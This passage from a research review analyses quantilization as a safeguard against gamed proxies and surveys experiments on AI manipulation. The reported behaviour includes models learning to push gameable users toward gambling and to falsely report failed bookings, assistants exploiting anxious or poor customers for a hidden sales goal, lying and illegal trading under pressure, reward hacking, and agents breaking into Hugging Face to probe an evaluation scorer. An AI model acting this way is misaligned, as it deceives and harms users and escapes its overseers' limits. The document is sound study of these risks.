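Even when the guarantee applies, designers have to choose $q$. Let $C$ be the base policy's expected cost, and suppose the proxy never underrates an action. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its average proxy score minus $C/q$. To see what this implies, suppose the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction $q$ has an average score of $1-q/2$, so the guaranteed value is

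$$1-\frac q2-\frac Cq,$$

which is highest at $q=\sqrt{2C}$, as long as this is no more than 1.

| Expected cost $C$ of the base policy | Best $q$ | Guaranteed value at the best $q$ | Guaranteed value at $q=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.625 |

Designers who underestimate $C$ will choose too small a $q$. Reviewing a sample of answers may not reveal the mistake. If one in a million answers does 1,000 units of harm, such answers add 0.001 to $C$, but a review of 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including one. These are worst-case figures, so the actual harm may be much smaller, for example if the harmful answers don't score well.

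A larger $q$ is safer but reduces performance more. The cap applies equally to manipulation and to brilliant honest ideas, so if people would think of the best answer only once in a million conversations, a quantilizer with $q=0.05$ gives it at most once in 50,000. That may be acceptable for an assistant whose users mostly need good answers of a familiar kind, but it is a serious drawback for research, where people want ideas they would not have had themselves. MIRI reports that Taylor has a partial remedy, *targeted-impact* quantilization, which requires the system to have a low impact only in some restricted domain.

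### Repeated choices

Quantilizing many times weakens the protection, though how much depends on how the harms combine. In 1,000 conversations with gameable users, the base policy manipulates once on average and the quantilizer 20 times. If the conversations don't affect each other and their harms add up, the expected harm is still at most 20 times the base policy's. But with 20 manipulations expected, at least one is nearly certain, so a 2% cap per conversation is not enough if a single case would be a catastrophe.

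The guarantee gets much worse if harm comes from a combination of steps and each step is quantilized separately. Suppose an assistant can isolate a user from their friends through ten innocuous messages, each of which careful advisers send one time in 20. If the base policy chooses each message independently, it completes the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. Now suppose the assistant quantilizes each message with $q=0.05$, and the next message of the sequence always scores highest. That message makes up exactly the top 5%, so the assistant sends all ten every time. This makes the harm $20^{10}$ times more likely, rather than at most 20 times.

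The designers could instead have the assistant quantilize over whole plans. It would then choose from the top 5% of complete ten-message sequences and would pick the harmful one at most once in about 500 billion attempts.

This restores the original factor of 20 but can greatly reduce performance. Suppose the approval rates of honest answers have a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing from the top 5% in each of 1,000 independent conversations raises average approval by about 0.10. Choosing from the top 5% of complete sets of 1,000 answers raises it by only about 0.003 per conversation, because good and bad answers within a set largely average out. Designers have to decide how long a period of behaviour to treat as one choice, and the safe length depends on which harms can build up over time.

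An intermediate option is to cap how often the system reaches each *situation* at $1/q$ times the base policy's rate. This limits harms that depend on the current situation, such as a user having stopped seeing friends. It does not limit harms that depend on the whole sequence of events, unless the description of the situation includes that history.

### Choosing at random among high rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, even though the true reward may be zero. They considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate this assumption. They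 instead limited how many states of the environment can have corrupt rewards.

The quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random, with equal probability, from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Picking this way requires no human demonstrations, but good states have to be common. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that for every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$.

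Let $r$ be the largest fraction of states that can be corrupt. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $r/(1-\delta)$. In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing and the others are worth $\delta$, so the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{r}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt r$, which gives an average reward of at least $(1-\sqrt r)^2$ per step. *Regret* is the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Since no agent can average more than 1, the regret per step is at most $1-(1-\sqrt r)^2$. This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt and 0.19 if 1% are. It doesn't depend on how much extra reward the corrupt states appear to offer. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents that maximize expected reward can have a regret close to 1 under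 the same assumptions.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. An agent that chose the corrupt tile over a goal tile would gain at most 0.1 in observed reward and lose 0.9 in true reward. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the true reward an agent would average by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

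| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing agent, range over three thresholds | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile to gain that 0.1. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent did about as well as theory predicts. With one goal tile it did worse, especially at the highest threshold. All three thresholds (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) leave the same two tiles to choose from, so the agent evidently didn't choose evenly between them. The results also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

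Choosing randomly among *policies* would not have the same effect. If a thousand routes lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a randomly chosen high-scoring route nearly always ends in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe a more general agent that spreads its choice over policies that earn their rewards in different states, but they call it impractical because it needs far too much data and computation.

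They also discuss a real agent trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. They speculate that a quantilizing agent could give up about that much of its score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies instead.

### Learning from people's best attempts

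Carey tested a version that needs much less computation, which ranks human demonstrations by the proxy and trains a neural network to imitate only the best ones. He used three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.
- In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer fell over.
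- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The true objective penalized this trick.

In all three tasks, the optimizers scored high on the proxy but badly on the true objective, where the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly outperformed plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines is therefore too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

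The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for a guarantee, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that the system has only a sample of demonstrations and that the network imitates the selected ones imperfectly. The limited sample may have mattered in Video Pinball, where the top eighth of the 380 recorded games contains fewer than 50 games, compared with nearly 480 attempts in Hopper's top eighth. In Hopper, leaning forward somewhat probably does help the robot move, so selecting for the proxy also selected better attempts.

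### Quantilizers and power-seeking

Another result may seem to contradict the guarantee. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli argue that many decision rules besides maximization tend to favour power, meaning keeping options open. They call a rule *retargetable* if changing its objective can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If a system can reach more outcomes by staying switched on than by allowing a shutdown, most ways of assigning utility to the outcomes favour staying on. The rules they cover include quantilizers whose base policy gives every option the same probability.

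Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, three of which require the system to stay on. With $q=0.25$, the quantilizer always picks the outcome with the highest utility. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities to the outcomes, the system stays on. The count is the same whether the chosen outcome is better than shutdown by a large margin or by a millionth. The result concerns a tendency across possible objectives, and doesn't establish how much a system gains from power or how much harm it does with that power.

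It also relies on the uniform base policy. If the base policy instead accepts shutdown 99.7% of the time and gives each of the other three outcomes a probability of 0.1%, then with $q=0.05$ the system stays on at most 6% of the time, whatever its objective.

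## What experiments and incidents show

One experiment trained a language model on feedback from simulated users, and in one version only a small minority of those users could be gamed. Of the available experiments, this one most closely resembles the assistant with the thumbs-up button. Other studies mostly test how already trained models respond to a goal, bonus or penalty in the prompt, and only a few vary the size of the incentive.

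### Training on feedback from gameable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In separate conversations, the model acted as a therapist for people with habits such as gambling or smoking, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time, and answered political questions. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the model learned to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

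When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged people to gamble or steal, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The original model had hardly ever done such things, and the training method could discover them only through random variation in the model's replies. This suggests that a well-behaved assistant can stumble on manipulation, at least when it fits into one or two replies.

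In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users gameable, at fractions including 50%, 10% and 2%. Even at 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in gameable users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the fraction shrank.

When a smaller share of users is gameable, the average incentive falls, but the incentive with each gameable user stays the same. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small average incentive offers little protection when a system can recognise its opportunities. It doesn't test the effect of a small gain per user, because the researchers never varied how much gameable users liked being encouraged.

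Two features of the training probably made the rare opportunities easier to learn. If all conversations are ranked together and the 2% with gameable users get the highest ratings, they make up 32% of the top sixteenth. The ratings also contained little noise, because the researchers averaged all ten possible ratings for each reply, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave to each. Real thumbs-up ratings are noisier, so learning from them would take more conversations.

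### How the model recognised gameable users

In the main experiment, the model could read a short profile of each user. The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the others described them as independent. This is a generous hint, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable:

- Without a profile, but with a first message that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned to manipulate faster than before.
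- When the first message gave little away, the model had difficulty telling users apart in conversations with one reply but none in conversations with two.
- When the profile differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not. This too was faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because calling a user gullible had made the model more careful.
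- When both types started with identical messages, the model could only find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The last result would differ if fewer users were gameable. In the running example, with true- and false-positive rates of 75% and 20%, the incentive size for manipulation is +0.11 if half of the users are gameable, but −0.07 if only 2% are. In the second case, an assistant with such poor information would do better to stay honest with everyone. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the two percentages to depend on the share of gameable users.

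### Why the safeguards did little

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the assistant was trained on them. The researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well everywhere.

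With a filter in place, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this steering, although it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. So even a fairly simple training method replaced one kind of manipulation with another that was harder to detect.

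Standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no better at detecting the problem. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on these tests as the original model. Written reasoning was also misleading, because a model trained with 10% gameable users nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Stated concern for users is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has a motive strong enough to outweigh a higher score.

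All of these results come from simulated users, and in most of the conversations the same small model generated both the assistant's and the users' messages. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real people respond like the gameable simulated users, but the simulation can't show how many do. Training over up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation over many messages.

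The basic result also held for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which became more harmful under the same training. There is some evidence from real people as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who check their answers.

But training a model under an incentive to deceive doesn't always have a visible effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model deceived in 51% of cases when its prompt gave it an incentive to do so. Further training to favour the business's interests raised this rate by up to 8 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. There may have been no clear increase because the training was limited and the reward rarely occurred. Training towards honesty, combined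 with a reward for the outcome, lowered the rate to 40%.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Before researchers trained models on gameable users, they studied the simpler question of how true quality changes as a system optimizes an imperfect reward model harder. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized language models against these proxies, and checked the results with the large model.

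The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the change in the large model's score followed the curve

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\beta$ is small, the peak comes later, but the curve still turns down eventually. Larger proxy reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The size of the language model made little difference to how far the proxy and the large model disagreed.

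Later results are more mixed. Karwowski and colleagues found that true quality declined in only a minority of their random environments, and Khalaf and colleagues described conditions under which it can keep rising. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites the 2022 experiment among its evidence that reward hacking grows with optimization, but adds that the field lacks a theory of when and why models hack their rewards.

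These experiments support the premise that more optimization can turn a harmless proxy error into a harmful one. They don't isolate the effect of an incentive's size, because a reward model makes many errors at once, some large and some small, and the curve shows only the combined result.

### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A business that deploys an assistant can give it a goal that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far 15 models would pursue such a goal, and whether they would use a customer's weaknesses to do so. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then instructed it to promote the other, which produced 619,600 replies.

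The table shows how often the models steered customers towards the option the business wanted. The reward prompt in the last column stated the same goal and added a score of 100 points for success and 0 for failure.

| Model | No goal | Stated goal | Goal with reward prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 12.0% | 46.2% | 62.0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 13.9% | 56.2% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13.1% | 49.3% | 66.9% |
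| OLMo-2 7B | 18.2% | 58.1% | 75.8% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.2% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 17.1% | 65.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.0% | 51.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.2% | 55.1% | 69.7% |
| **Nine open models together** | **13.9%** | **54.1%** | **69.3%** |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
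| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.1% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 8.4% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 82.9% |

The reward prompt changed two things at once, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of a larger incentive. Besides offering points, the prompt told the model to think about what the customer "believes, wants and fears" and to write the reply most likely to succeed. That instruction to persuade might have had the same effect without any points. Jiang and colleagues never tried 10 points or 1,000. Another prompt offered no points but said that management and the legal team had approved the goal, and it raised the rate for the open models from 54.1% to 62.5%. That increase is more than half as large as the one with the reward prompt.

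To test whether models targeted vulnerable people, Jiang and colleagues added one sentence to the customer's message, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and compared the replies with those to a message stating the opposite. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. In the open models, the stated goal raised the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with enough. With the reward prompt, these differences grew to 11.6 and 15.8 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject got slightly fewer exploitative replies than those who said they knew a lot, and having no one to ask made no difference.

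Instructing the open models to hide the goal reduced steering to 26.2%. They still targeted customers who were short of money, with a difference of 10.2 points, but the difference for anxious customers disappeared.

The results bear on the premise that a system can find a way to manipulate the people it talks to. Most of these models could recognise a weakness from a single sentence and exploit it without any training for the task. But none of them had anything to gain in the sense of the running example, because the points existed only in the prompt and no reply changed how the model behaved later. The models were also following an instruction to sell, so they did not have to discover that manipulation is rewarded.

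The scenarios were synthetic and ended after one reply. Two language models labelled the replies, and their labels agreed well on whether a reply steered the customer but less well on whether it was exploitative. The study didn't measure whether customers would follow the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o pursued a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but people still rated the advisers as helpful.

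### Experiments that change the size of the stakes

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) come closer to testing incentive size. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios and varied the stakes, the difficulty of the task and the instructions about honesty.

In one bargaining game, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens. Each copy has a private valuation and receives tokens in proportion to the valuation it states, so it gets more by exaggerating. The researchers told the models to expect a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating their valuation. They chose 80 because it was roughly the break-even point for lying when the two valuations were most unequal, and 250 so that lying could never leave a copy better off. They counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the true valuation by more than 10%.

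The penalty influenced lying more than anything else in the game, with an average effect of 0.250 on the paper's standardized scale, compared with 0.112 for the instructions about honesty. Under the penalty of 250, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. This supports the premise that capable models weigh gains against losses. It also gives some support to the opposing view, because a large enough expected penalty deterred them.

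However, the three penalties make lying clearly profitable, close to break-even at best, or clearly unprofitable. None of them leaves a small but certain gain, which is the case in dispute. The game could provide a finer test. If the true valuations are 1 and 100 and both copies are honest, the first gets about one token and the second about 99. If only one copy exaggerates, the first could gain up to 99 tokens but the second only one. But the lie rate combines both copies, so it doesn't show whether the one with less to gain lied less often.

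The count of lies may also include some harmless ones. In one published transcript, a copy with a valuation of 80 openly suggests that both state 80, which would split the tokens evenly. The other copy, whose valuation is 1, agrees, and the scoring rule counts its statement as a lie.

A sales task provides the most direct comparison of incentive sizes. A model answered a buyer's questions about a product after reading that nobody tracked its performance, that it would earn 10 points per sale, or that it would earn 100. The stakes had an average effect of only 0.010 on how often it gave misleading or false answers, compared with 0.087 for how defective the product was. The 100-point prompt also called sales the model's primary measure of performance, which should have strengthened the effect, if anything.

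Points offered in a prompt seem to be an unreliable substitute for a reward that shapes training, but Zaman and colleagues go too far in concluding that stating an incentive in a prompt does nothing unless the incentive is part of the task's rules. When models rated candidates for a committee, the effect was a sizeable 0.181, even though that incentive also consisted only of words, according to the paper's appendix. When models sorted email, the average effect was small, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded about as strongly as models did in the committee task.

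Two experiments on effort suggest that a model can treat one outcome as better than another without working harder for it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promising models $0.50 for each correct answer had no consistent effect on accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models didn't write better when working for outcomes they valued more, according to their earlier choices, even when the gap in value was large. Neither result concerns misbehaviour.

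*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested cheating more directly, in puzzles with a deliberate loophole. Prompts that made winning seem more important, up to an "existential" level, hardly changed how often five models cheated. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. By contrast, *DecepEval* (2026) found that in eight of nine models, an incentive produced more deception than any other single condition, such as pressure or opportunity. It didn't compare small incentives with large ones.

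### Gradual and sudden responses

Some models respond gradually to a cost. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studied teams in which an agent could make a query at its own expense. As the cost rose from 0 to 0.30, one model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, went from querying in about 49% of cases to 20%. At 0.40 it queried in about 24%, a difference well within the margin of error. This is evidence about shirking rather than manipulation, but a perfect optimizer facing identical choices would normally stop querying all at once when the cost exceeded the benefit.

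*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) raised a target instead of a reward and found a sudden switch to rule-breaking. Eight models traded under rules they could break. While they could meet the target with legal trades, none broke the rules. Once legal trades could no longer meet it, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, and seven of the eight models went from no violations to between 90% and 100%. In a matching test where the target stayed within legal reach, there were no violations.

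The models behaved much like a satisficer whose threshold rules out every honest option. A second task suggests that the shortfall needn't be large. Its cost target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, about 5% below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid it. Someone watching for a gradual increase in violations would have noticed only after most of the models had switched to paying the illegal wage.

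None of these studies varies only the size of the reward for the same manipulation during training, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. One could adapt the therapy conversations so that manipulation raises gameable users' approval by 0.40, 0.04 or 0.004, and vary the amount of training separately. If only noise in the ratings protects users, a gain ten times smaller should take about a hundred times as many conversations to learn. If something else protects them, such as a trained aversion to dishonesty, the model might never learn to manipulate users for the smallest gain.

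### More capable models

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) used simple games to test whether models that reason better also deceive more. A model chose between two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player moved. In the competitive version, misleading the other player could earn the model points. In another, every outcome was worth zero, and in a third, both players did best by cooperating.

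Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models without prompting any of them to deceive. All 18 misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning tended to misrepresent their choices more often, but this is a correlation, and the models also differed in how they were trained. The study compared conditions with and without an incentive to deceive, but it did not vary the size of the incentive.

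The bargaining game adds a reason capability might matter. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six models that didn't reason before answering, lied about as often under a penalty of 250 as under none. It wasn't especially dishonest overall, but it didn't seem to take the penalty into account. The reasoning models nearly stopped lying when it no longer benefited them. One model without reasoning is thin evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, capability makes behaviour depend more on whether manipulation benefits the model. Greater capability can then reduce manipulation as well as increase it.

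Results for the sales assistants were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models pursued the stated goal more often, from 48.3% for the smallest to 55.1% for the largest. The middle model did so least in the OLMo-2 family and most in the Mistral family. The newer GPT models were far less likely to do so than the older one, and GPT-5.4 mini even exploited customers less when the customers were short of money. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, was among the most exploitative. Developers' training choices evidently matter at least as much as capability here. Two of the GPT models show that a capable assistant needn't exploit a weakness just because a prompt gives it a reason to.

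### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident shows that agents can take drastic steps outside their task in pursuit of something connected with a score, but it doesn't establish that they did so for a small gain. To work out the size of the incentive, one would have to know what score the agents could have reached legitimately, how much the information about the scorer would have added, and what risk of detection or penalty they took into account, if any. The attack could have been worth a great deal to them, or nothing if they misjudged how useful the information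 would be.

A single case does not show how behaviour changes with the stakes. That would require comparing similar agents in similar evaluations with more or less to gain, including agents that did not act on the incentive. Cases of inaction rarely become news, so a collection of known incidents would exaggerate how often agents act on an incentive, whatever its size.
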